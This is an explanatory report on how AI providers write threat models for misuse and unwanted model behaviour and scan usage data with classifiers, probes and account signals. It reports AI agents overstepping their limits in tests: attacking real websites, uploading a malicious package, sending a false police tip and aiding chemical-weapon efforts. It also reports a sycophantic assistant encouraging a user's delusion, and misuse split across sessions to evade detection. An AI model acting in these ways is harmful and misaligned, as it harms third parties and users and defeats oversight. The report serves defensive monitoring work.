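# Shared threat models for AI misuse and unwanted behaviour, and the scanning of usage data for signs of them

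## What threat models and usage data are

Companies that run large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep records of how people use them. Analysts at these companies search the records for people who use a model to do harm, and for harmful things a model does unasked. They first need a description, usually called a threat model, of who or what would do the harm, how, and what traces it would leave. When a company shares its threat models, others can look for dangers they have not yet encountered.

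Sharing matters because each provider sees only its own traffic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who used or tried to use OpenAI's models and those of another American laboratory, so neither company's logs could show all of their activity. Much of an operation may also happen away from any AI model. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that ran influence campaigns in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fake material. The reports gave OpenAI an unusually frank but partly false view of the operation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says that OpenAI could not corroborate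 all the claims in the reports, and that the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for.

Governments hold almost none of this traffic. Officials learn of a problem when a developer briefs them voluntarily or files a formal report on an event that meets a set definition, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body through which six large developers share threat information. Chinese rules go further. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a survey by an AI safety advocacy group, cites a requirement that generative AI providers there inform the authorities "promptly" when they detect misuse. The pledges by Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the same survey concern what a new model can do, so a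 government would not learn from them what users are doing with it.

A provider searching its own records finds only what somebody has described beforehand or can recognise on sight. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only when it began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. The tests ran without the usual monitoring, so the delay may not be typical of ordinary use, but it shows that evidence can go unnoticed in a provider's records for months.

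### Threat models, misuse and unwanted behaviour

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of some entity, such as a piece of data, a host or a system. This definition is a little narrow for AI models, because the harm often falls on people far from the provider's own systems. In this report, a threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, what steps they would take, what the AI system would contribute, and what signs this would leave. The account includes the AI system's contribution because criminals can do many things without AI, and a description that omits it doesn't show what the provider could prevent. It includes the signs so that the provider can search for them.

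The phrase "who or what" allows for cases where the actor is the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a threat model for sabotage by an AI system, and an earlier Anthropic report (2025) covered only harm caused largely by a model's own actions, excluding cases where people's harmful intentions play the central part. The two main terms also differ by actor. Misuse is the use of a model by a person or group to cause harm or break the provider's rules. Unwanted behaviour is harmful or unauthorised conduct by the model itself, whatever the user intended.

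That line is easy to draw when a user asks for malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The model evidently contributed a great deal, perhaps most of the technical work, but this is misuse because the purpose was the seller's. If the model had refused, it would have been attempted misuse.

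An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Cases where an agent enters a system nobody told it to enter are harder to classify. This happened in the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code. Another, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Both actions count as unwanted behaviour, because the definition depends on conduct and authorisation, and nobody had authorised attacks on those companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* rightly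 notes that no model had decided to break out. One could object that the label blames the model for somebody's configuration error, but that error also belongs in the threat model, as one of the steps that led to the harm.

An agent can also misbehave without breaking into anything. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further incidents, including a false homicide tip that one of its agents sent to the Philadelphia police during automated testing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude web access after model submits fake police tip*. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The agents used public web forms that anyone may fill in, but they had no legitimate reason to submit them.

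The third case is an assistant that encourages a user's delusion. Suppose a man comes to believe that strangers are sending him coded messages, and the assistant agrees and helps him decode them. This is hardly misuse, because he means no harm. It also isn't what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, because here the model goes along with everything the user wants. The nearest established category is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they would like to hear. Anthropic counted sycophancy as a form of misalignment but left it out of its analysis of sabotage. Under the definition above, the case is unwanted behaviour, because the replies do harm whatever the user intended. It is also likely to be hard to find, because the user may be pleased with every reply and never complain, and there may be no single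 message that breaks a rule.

Some cases involve both misuse and unwanted behaviour. In certain tests of computer use, two of Anthropic's models knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts toward chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). With a real user, that would be misuse by the person and unwanted behaviour by the model. It makes sense to record both because they need different remedies. The provider can close the person's account, but that doesn't change the model.

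### What usage data contains

Usage data means the records a provider holds of how its models are used. What it holds varies with the product and the contract, but the main kinds are these:

| Kind of data | Typical contents | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompts, replies, uploaded files | What the user asked for and what the model supplied |
| Tool calls | Commands, web requests and file edits by the model, with their results | What an agent did |
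| Account data | Sign-up details, organisation, earlier violations | Whether several accounts belong together |
| Payment data | Card or billing details | Common control of accounts that look separate |
| Network data | Internet addresses, device details | Rough location, shared equipment |
| Timing | When requests arrive, and how fast | Working hours, automation, coordination |

Everything below the first two rows is metadata in the loose sense, and it can matter more than the text. *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's files in which a weapons engineering group in Yemen used the company's coding tool to write guidance software. The group ran several instances of the model at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. It concealed what the software was for and split the work so that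 no single session revealed the full intent. An analyst reading one session at a time might see ordinary flight-control programming. The analyst has to link the sessions to see the weapons programme, and the text alone is seldom enough to link them.

Analysts have to read chat logs and agent transcripts differently. A chat log consists of messages between a person and a model. Any harm usually happens later and elsewhere, when the person sends the email or runs the program, so the analyst has to infer purpose from words. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or agent run, including tool calls and their results, so with an agent the harmful act itself may be in the record. Anthropic gives examples such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. But an agent may work for hours from one line of instruction, leaving a long record with very little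 from the user. The instructions may also be factually wrong. In the July incidents they described a simulation, and a reader could have learned that the targets were real only from the data the network returned.

### Indicators, classifiers and how to score them

An indicator is an observable sign in usage data that a described threat may be present. Both the term and the idea come from computer security, where NIST (2017) applied the term to technical traces suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or past. In a provider's records, an indicator might be one payment card used for thirty accounts, or repeated requests to rewrite a program until antivirus software no longer detects it. Both can be innocent, since a university might pay for thirty accounts and a security firm might test its own product. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*,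 therefore advise organisations to attach a note to each indicator explaining its intended use, how to interpret it and how it relates to others. They also want a way to retract indicators that turn out to be wrong.

Some indicators are simple rules. Others need a classifier, a model that scores how well a text or transcript fits a defined category, such as "asks for working malware", and flags anything above a chosen threshold. Three figures help assess the results. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly belong to the category. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to it, and recall is the share of cases belonging to it that are flagged.

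If 10 of 10,000 conversations ask for working malware, the base rate is 0.1 percent. A classifier that flags 50 conversations, including 8 of those 10, has a precision of 16 percent (8 of 50) and a recall of 80 percent (8 of 10). Its precision is low because harmless conversations are so common. It wrongly flagged only 42 of the 9,990 harmless ones, about 0.4 percent, but those make up about five-sixths of its flags. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations had asked for malware and the classifier had made errors at the same rates, it would have caught 80 and wrongly flagged about 42, giving a precision of 66 percent. A precision figure therefore means little to another company without the base rate.

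Recall is harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can work out precision by reading the 50 flagged conversations, but finding the 2 that the classifier missed would mean searching the 9,950 it did not flag. The base rate is hard to measure for the same reason, and it can't be calculated from published cases. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for incidents like those of July, but all four cases it found came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so dividing four by 481 million does not give the rate in everyday use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

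### The working cycle

The terms fit together in a cycle of seven steps.

1. **Describe the threat.** An analyst writes down the actor, the steps, the model's contribution and the expected signs.
2. **Derive indicators.** The analyst turns the expected signs into things that a program or a person can look for in the records the provider actually holds.
3. **Scan.** Rules and classifiers run over conversations, transcripts and accounts, and produce flags.
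4. **Review.** People, often with a model's help, read the flagged material in context and judge whether the threat is really there.
5. **Act.** The provider restricts or bans accounts. Where the trouble lies in the model, it changes the model, its tools or its permissions.
6. **Share.** The provider passes on what would help other companies or the authorities, without exposing users who have done nothing wrong.
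7. **Revise the description.** The analyst corrects the threat model in light of what the review found and how the actors responded.

Anthropic writes that in each of its 2026 cases it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The Yemeni case suggests what such findings might add to a threat model. One addition would be the splitting of work across sessions, which calls for indicators at the account level. Another would be the offline simulation toolkit that, according to Anthropic, the group had already built and could run without the company's model, so a ban stops less than one might hope.

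Work can also enter the cycle through an outside tip, or when a tool that analyses conversations in aggregate, such as Anthropic's Clio, finds a pattern that nobody had described. In both cases, the analyst writes the threat model afterwards. Without such entry points, every threat model would come from a case the provider had already caught, and the scans would get better at finding similar actors but not other kinds.

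### Where the practice comes from

Threat modelling began with engineers who asked how someone might attack a system they were building or running. The method has never been fully settled, and NIST still listed its draft guidance, *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), as unfinished in January 2025. Threat intelligence developed alongside threat modelling and starts from the attackers, recording who they are and how they have behaved in real cases. Its best-known product is ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. By 2023 it listed over 300 techniques, grouped under 14 tactics, or aims that an attacker might have. An older scheme, Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", divides an attack into seven steps in a fixed order, on the theory that blocking any one step stops the whole attack. Real attackers skip steps and return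 to earlier ones, which is one reason why Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, preferred ATT&CK as a pattern for AI.

Existing catalogues dealt mainly with attacks on AI models, such as tricking one into ignoring its safeguards, so Ee and colleagues proposed a second catalogue of the ways people use models to attack others. Misuse threat models roughly serve that purpose. Ee and colleagues acknowledged that the approach works poorly where no specific malicious actor causes the harm. Their idea of an actor could extend to an AI system pursuing its own goals, but the delusion case and the misconfigured test involve no adversary. The security tradition is therefore less useful for unwanted behaviour than for misuse.

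Online platforms added experience with abuse by their own users. Meta, for example, publishes quarterly integrity reports on its platforms, which cover its action against influence operations, though the Future of Life Institute had found no such reports on its AI models as of July 2025. AI providers began publishing similar reports in 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on 14 February, is the earliest in the institute's list. Using information from Microsoft, OpenAI had closed accounts connected with five groups affiliated with China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models to translate papers, fix code, research targets and draft text probably meant for phishing. OpenAI judged that its models at the time gave them only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive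 uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed on 30 May, and Google and Anthropic published misuse reports in early 2025. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting on seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons.

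## Writing a misuse threat model that others can use

The misuse reports that companies have published since 2024 describe what particular groups did on particular services. An analyst at another company can learn from such a case, but before she can search her own records for similar activity, whoever writes the threat model has to work out which parts of the case are likely to recur. The writer has to assume a reader who has never seen the original conversations, runs a different product and keeps different records.

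The closest thing to an official template is in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), draft guidance for developers of large general-purpose models. NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" that cover the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. These profiles suit a developer deciding how to release a model. A company that also wants to find the threat in its usage data needs a few more fields, chiefly the signs to look for, the strength of the evidence and a date. The nine-field template below serves both purposes.

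### The fields, filled in for a fraud ring

Suppose a consumer group sends an AI provider the message histories of three people who lost money in the same investment scam. The scammers met them on a messaging app, chatted for weeks and then steered them to a fake trading site. In one history, a scammer had pasted in a reply that still included a line an AI assistant had evidently written to him, offering a warmer version of his message. The provider's analyst might write the threat model below. The scam ring and all the figures are fictional.

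| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and resources | A criminal group of about 12 operators who work from scripts. They write well in one language and have targets in four. They buy ordinary consumer subscriptions and have little technical skill. |
| Goal | Money from private savers. The group has no interest in any particular victim. |
| Steps to the harm | Find targets, open a conversation, build trust over weeks, send the target to a fake trading site, take deposits, stall requests for withdrawals, move the money. |
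| Limiting step | Building trust. Unaided, each operator can keep up about 50 convincing conversations a month. |
| What the model adds | Fluent replies in the target's language that fit what the target has just written. Each operator manages about 150 conversations a month, against 100 with the translation software and stock scripts available in October 2026. |
| Size of harm | About 18 victims and $144,000 a month, of which the assistant accounts for $48,000. |
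| Indicators | Accounts that share a payment card or device and ask for replies to many strangers in one persona; pasted chats that all lead to the same trading site; requests to explain why a customer must pay before withdrawing. |
| Confidence and evidence | High that the scam exists (three victims' histories). Moderate that an assistant writes the replies (one leftover line). Low for the figures (estimates). Nobody has tested the indicators. |
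| Date of review | Written 7 October 2026. Review by 7 April 2027, or sooner after a new model release or a new report of the ring. |

The actor's skills and resources determine what the AI model can add to their abilities and where traces of misuse will appear. Twelve people with consumer subscriptions will probably show up as a cluster of similar accounts, whereas a larger operation with its own programmers might send everything through one business account. NIST notes that a single capability can require several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. It is usually better to describe the actor by skill and money than by name, because the next group will have a different name and other companies can't verify the name.

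Knowing an actor's goal helps predict what they will do when a provider blocks them. A scam ring that only wants money will move to another assistant or another kind of scam as soon as that pays better. The goal also distinguishes the ring from people whose text looks the same, such as a bank's fraud trainer who writes sample scam messages for staff. The goal is often the least certain entry because analysts have to infer it from behaviour.

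The list of steps should include those that don't involve an AI system. NIST points out that harm often depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier. The ring also needs a messaging app, a web host and bank accounts, so three other kinds of company could interrupt it. An AI provider that sees the whole chain can tell which of these companies to warn.

The limiting step is the part of the chain that holds the actor back today, and it probably deserves the most thought. If the model speeds up some other step, the harm hardly changes. Suppose the ring could move only $60,000 a month through the bank accounts it controls, but could already take in $96,000 with translation software alone. The assistant would then add nothing. NIST similarly says that for weapons, existing controls on physical materials may determine the real risk far more than a model's abilities do.

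The entry has to say what the model is being compared with, because what it adds always depends on the comparison. The assistant adds 100 conversations per operator a month compared with working unaided, but 50 compared with using translation software. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which comparison it came from. NIST uses the term "marginal risk" for the difference a model makes relative to the tools an actor already has, and suggests looking for it in the scale, frequency, cost and effectiveness of what the actor does.

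The author should show the arithmetic behind the estimated size of the harm. Twelve operators with 150 conversations each reach 1,800 people a month. If 1 in 100 pays, losing $8,000 on average, there are 18 victims and $144,000 in losses. The same calculation with 100 conversations each gives $96,000, so the assistant accounts for the other $48,000. The weak point is the assumption that 1 in 100 still pays when each operator is handling three times as many people. The share could fall because the operators give each person less attention, or rise because the messages are better. Another company with better data can replace that figure and redo the calculation, which it couldn't do if the entry were just "high".

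Any one of the ring's indicators could be innocent, but together they are much stronger evidence of misuse. The author should also state what kind of record each indicator needs, because a company that sells through resellers may hold no payment data and would have to rely on the text.

A single confidence grade for the whole document would hide the difference between the ring's existence, which is almost certain, and its takings, which are guesswork. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already has a scale for whether anyone really uses a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines its three grades: "Feasible" for techniques that have worked in research, "Demonstrated" for those that have worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" for those that a threat actor has used in a real incident. Writing scam replies with an assistant would count as Realized if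 the leftover line is genuine. The grades don't measure how common or harmful a technique is, so they can't replace the other entries. Naming the origin of each piece of evidence also helps, because otherwise two companies that received the same complaint from the same consumer group may each take the other's report as confirmation.

The review date matters because the comparison will become outdated. Translation software will improve, and the figure of 100 conversations will be wrong within a year or so. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a limit of twelve months between assessments of the largest developers' safety frameworks, and less if a serious incident or a material change in the model casts doubt on them. The review interval for the ring is shorter, at six months, because scammers can change their script in an afternoon.

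### How threat models go wrong

A common mistake is to name a category of misuse without describing an actor. An analyst who is given just the category "AI-enabled fraud" can search only for the subject of fraud. That search would find a fraud ring. It would also find novelists, fraud-prevention trainers and the people the provider most wants to help, pensioners who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam. If the author specifies an actor who writes to many strangers in one persona, the search will exclude most of these innocent users.

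Some harms leave no sign in a provider's records. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) notes in its current data file that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes it hard to counter. The fraud ring could likewise run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. In that case, the accurate entry under indicators is "none in our records", with a note of who might see something, such as the messaging app or a bank. A vague indicator added to fill the gap, such as "interest in foreign investments", would flag thousands of customers and probably no criminals.

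The opposite mistake is a description so detailed that it teaches readers how to cause the harm. A threat model for a biological weapon that listed each laboratory step, the usual errors and how to avoid them would be more dangerous than most of the conversations it was meant to catch. A reasonable test is whether a hostile reader could do something after reading the description that they couldn't do before. For the ring, it is enough to write that operators stall withdrawals, without including the wording that works best.

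To address this problem, NIST suggests that organisations share sensitive details only with selected parties, such as national security authorities. A threat model could have an open version that describes the actor, the goal and the limiting step in general terms, and a restricted annex for the rest. The indicators usually belong in the annex, even when they wouldn't teach anyone how to commit a crime, because a ring that knows the provider is looking for shared payment cards will buy more cards to avoid detection. The labels for who may read what are a matter for the exchange between companies.

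### From a threat model to a capability threshold

Most misuse threat models lead to classifiers, account bans and changes to a model's refusals. A few lead the developer to commit to holding back a model, or to stopping its training, until it has adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of the safety frameworks of the Forum's six members at the time, explains how developers choose the threats that warrant such a commitment. The model must add something that existing tools don't, the harm must be very large, there must be a credible path to it, and it may come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo.

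The fraud ring is too small to count as a catastrophic risk, which developers take to mean severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The ring takes about $1.7 million a year, so reaching $20 billion in a year would require more than 11,000 such rings. Fraud as a whole might well do damage on that scale, but through many separate crimes that banks and police can respond to as they happen. Anthropic therefore covers fraud in its Usage Policy, the rules for customers, rather than in its catastrophic-risk frameworks.

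For threats that qualify, analysts may start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help someone cause it. Or they may start with something the model can do and ask who might abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining both approaches, with help from forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. The analysts then narrow a broad fear to a scenario that specifies the adversary's tasks, the model capabilities that would help with them, and the other tools needed.

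The developer then identifies a capability that the actor in this scenario lacks and needs. The Forum calls this an "enabling capability threshold" and gives PhD-level proficiency in biology as an example. Meta describes such capabilities as "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". A model that reaches the threshold is not necessarily dangerous in use, but the developer must then decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Meta's answer depends partly on the form of release, since a model that anyone can download is harder to protect than one that stays on the company's servers. This approach lets the developer decide on its response in advance without building safeguards against abilities that no model has yet.

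The fraud ring illustrates the conversion, although no developer would set a threshold for it. The ring's limiting step is building trust, so the threshold might be that the model lets an operator who doesn't speak the target's language keep up three times as many convincing conversations as he could unaided. The developer could test this with volunteers. If the model reached the threshold, the developer would have to show that refusals, account checks and monitoring made the model's help unreliable enough to be acceptable.

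Each stage of this conversion loses something. NIST warns that developers may be unable to replicate a real attacker's time, money and specialist knowledge, and that an alarming result in a cheap test may disappear in a realistic one. It advises making a substitute task at least as easy as the real one, so that a team's failure at the substitute is evidence that an attacker would fail too. However, no test design can make up for a threat model that identifies the wrong limiting step. For example, if the real obstacle for scammers is moving the money, even a precise measurement of the quality of scam messages would be irrelevant.

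### Why thresholds at different companies are hard to compare

In June 2025 every Frontier Model Forum member's framework covered at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by models. The members agreed much less on how to measure what a model adds. The Forum's survey described the approaches of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as follows.

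| Developer (June 2025) | Point of comparison | When it might change its safeguards because of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The tools of 2023, for the assessment before safeguards | Another developer passes the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | Marginal risk, taking account of what rivals have released | A rival has verifiably released similar capabilities without comparable protection, and OpenAI can confirm that the change adds no meaningful risk of severe harm |
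| Google | Other widely available models, when it sets security levels | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols, or widely available models have similar capabilities and have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to stay more protective than that rival. Among the other members, Meta counted only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon also compared a model with what was already available.

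A made-up example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In a test, people with basic scientific training try to plan a dangerous piece of laboratory work. 10 percent succeed with the tools of 2023, 25 percent with the best models already on the market, and 30 percent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the 2023 tools, but only 5 compared with the models on the market. If two companies had these same results and the same threshold of 15 points but used different baselines, one would announce that its model had crossed a biological threshold and the other would announce that its model had not.

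Each method has a defect. When a company measures only against the current market, a rise from 10 to 30 percent can happen in four steps of 5 points without any model crossing the threshold, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed comparison avoids this, but it can force a careful company to withhold a model when equally capable ones are already on sale, which costs the company a great deal and may protect few people. I doubt either defect will go away while each company chooses its method alone, and the Forum treats the matter as unresolved.

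The choice of actor causes the same problem. The Forum's examples of biological and chemical threats include people of low or moderate skill who make a known chemical weapon, and highly skilled people who develop a new biological one. A model could help the less skilled group a great deal while hardly helping the experts. In cyber, evaluators typically ask whether a model could enable attacks that get past current defences, or whether it sharply reduces the expertise that a sophisticated attack requires. A pass on one of these questions is little evidence that the model would pass on the other.

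Even finding the relevant threshold can be difficult. By July 2026 the thresholds in Anthropic's main voluntary policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic covered cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. Someone who compared only the voluntary policies could wrongly conclude that Anthropic did not assess the cyber threat. Anthropic also revised the voluntary policy in February 2026, so the comparison with 2023 may no longer apply.

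Companies could keep their own thresholds and still make their results comparable. They would need to publish the skill of the people tested, the task, and the tools used for comparison, with a date. In the laboratory example, a reader who had all three success rates could work out the result under either company's rule.

### What the public starting points cover

For threats that involve breaking into computers, an author can start from MITRE's ATT&CK, which has established names for many of the attacker's steps. ATT&CK was built to describe intrusions, so the author has to add what an AI model contributes to each step. It is little help with the fraud ring, whose victims hand over their money willingly.

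ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a good source for a threat model about someone hijacking a company's agent, but a poor supplement for most misuse by paying customers. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, most of them cross-referenced to the corresponding tactic in ATT&CK, and in nearly all of them the AI system is the target. "Initial Access" means getting into an AI system, and "Impact" means disrupting or destroying one. The fraud ring does neither, because it pays for its subscription and the assistant works as intended. MITRE's practical work has the same emphasis. MITRE (2026) describes playbooks that defenders can use to imitate attacks, and the initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the chatbot reads.

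NIST's guidance comes closer. It addresses deliberate misuse, covers the actor and the marginal risk, and has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Its main limit is that it deals with serious risks to public safety and security and leaves out accidental harm. Its four-part threat profile also has no indicators, although NIST treats monitoring for misuse as a separate objective. The January 2025 text is only a second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments on it. An entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives the draft's status as "in consultation" and lists no step after that date.

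Providers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to write "systemic risk scenarios" for each large risk they identify. They must then model how the risk could come about and estimate its probability and severity. The drafters avoided the term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The Code covers more than misuse, since its list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to evade human oversight. It also directs signatories to use what they learn from monitoring and incidents when they identify risks, so usage data should inform the scenarios.

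The Code does not set a format for scenarios. Signatories decide how many are appropriate and how detailed to make them, and the glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk might materialise. Two companies could therefore both comply with documents that have no fields in common. Ordinary fraud would probably fall outside the Code, because much weaker models can write a persuasive message. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in the Code, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

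Someone writing a threat model could take the names of technical steps from ATT&CK, the evidence grades from ATLAS, the actor and marginal risk from NIST, and the estimate of probability and severity from the Code. None of the four includes a ready set of signs to look for in a provider's conversations and account data, so those have to come from companies that have seen the misuse.

### One common taxonomy, or several

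A taxonomy is a fixed list of categories for sorting threats. The reasons for sharing one are largely practical. If one company files the ring under fraud, another under impersonation and a third under spam, none of them will find the others' reports, and nobody can add up the cases. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by a technology consultancy, reports that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is plausible, though it is based on the consultancy's experience with its own projects and not on measurement. ATT&CK's names for the steps of an intrusion are useful largely because so many people already know them.

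A shared list of threats may lead people to look only for what is on it. This risk is greater with general-purpose models than in ordinary computer security because, as NIST observes, customers can apply them in areas the developer never considered. Lists also lag behind events. MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 but added the tactic of moving from one AI component to another, including through AI agents, only in October 2025. Harmful manipulation was not one of the Frontier Model Forum's three domains in June 2025, but Anthropic's compliance framework covered it six months later. If the industry had made its taxonomy final that June, analysts might have had no category for such a case.

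The Code of Practice deals with this by requiring signatories both to assess a specified list of risks and to go through an open process to identify others. That seems right for misuse as well. The fields of a threat model can be the same everywhere, because any misuse has an actor, a goal and a series of steps. The categories should be looser, with room for cases that fit none of them or several. Companies that disagreed about whether the ring was committing fraud or impersonation could still match their reports by the persona, the trading site and the way the operators stall withdrawals.

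## Flagging conversations and accounts that match a known threat

Once a threat model lists the signs of misuse or unwanted behaviour, the provider needs programs that can find those signs among millions of conversations. A list of known scam websites can't be used to detect a manipulative message, and a large model that could detect one costs too much to run on every conversation. Providers therefore combine several kinds of detector, using the cheap ones to select which conversations to run the expensive ones on.

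### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector compares new material with known material. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each uploaded file and looks it up in a list of fingerprints of known harmful files. A blocklist works the same way for words, phrases or web addresses. OpenAI (2025) lists both hash-matching and blocklists among its guardrails. Matching takes very little computation, and another company can use the same list the next day, but it finds only what somebody has already collected. A match also doesn't prove guilt, because the address of a fake trading site will appear in the conversations of both the scammers and the people they have cheated.

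A small text classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise wording that nobody has listed. It is good at recognising a subject, such as biology or computer security, but less reliable at recognising the user's purpose, which may depend on something the user wrote twenty messages earlier.

Another kind of classifier reads the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it reads and writes. The usual name for such a classifier is a probe. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

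p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

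Probes are harder to train than to run, because the training labels apply to a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that opening as 50 percent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not trigger a flag.

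A probe works only on the model it was built for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. Companies can share blocklists and written policies, but one company's probe would be useless on another's model. Probes are also awkward for searching old records, because text-only logs have to be run through the model again before a probe can score them.

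The most expensive detector is a large model that reads the whole exchange and compares it with a written policy. It can consider context, such as whether malware is part of a university exercise, and the provider can change what it looks for by editing the policy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), notes that checking every interaction with a second model of similar capability could double the cost of the service.

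Anthropic's constitutional classifiers combine a written policy with a cheaper detector. In Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the policy, or "constitution", sets out harmful and permitted categories of content. The developers use it to generate artificial examples and train classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate more examples. This could make threat models more useful to share, because a company that receives a good one could build a detector from it without seeing the sender's conversations.

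### Signals that exist only at account level

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful. According to the preview system card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI also runs automated checks across several conversations to catch dangers that no single conversation reveals. The Astra card omits details that could help attackers and does not list OpenAI's account signals, but four kinds of signal are common in work against fraud and spam.

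The program links two accounts when they share a payment card, a device or a telephone number. A group of linked accounts may belong to one operator. A shared payment card is usually stronger evidence than a shared internet address, because thousands of people at a university or on a mobile network can share one address.

Twelve accounts that become active at nine, pause together at lunchtime and go unused on the same public holiday probably belong to one office. Requests at exact intervals suggest that a program is sending them.

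The raw number of messages an account sends is weak evidence of misuse, since a programmer may send hundreds a day. A count of something in the threat model is more informative, such as the number of different strangers an account writes to in the same persona.

**Repeated templates.** A program can find messages that differ only in a name by breaking each message into overlapping runs of, say, five words and comparing the runs. If two messages contain 50 different runs between them and 40 occur in both, their similarity is 0.8. A prompt that thousands of people have copied from a website will also score high, so this signal works best together with another.

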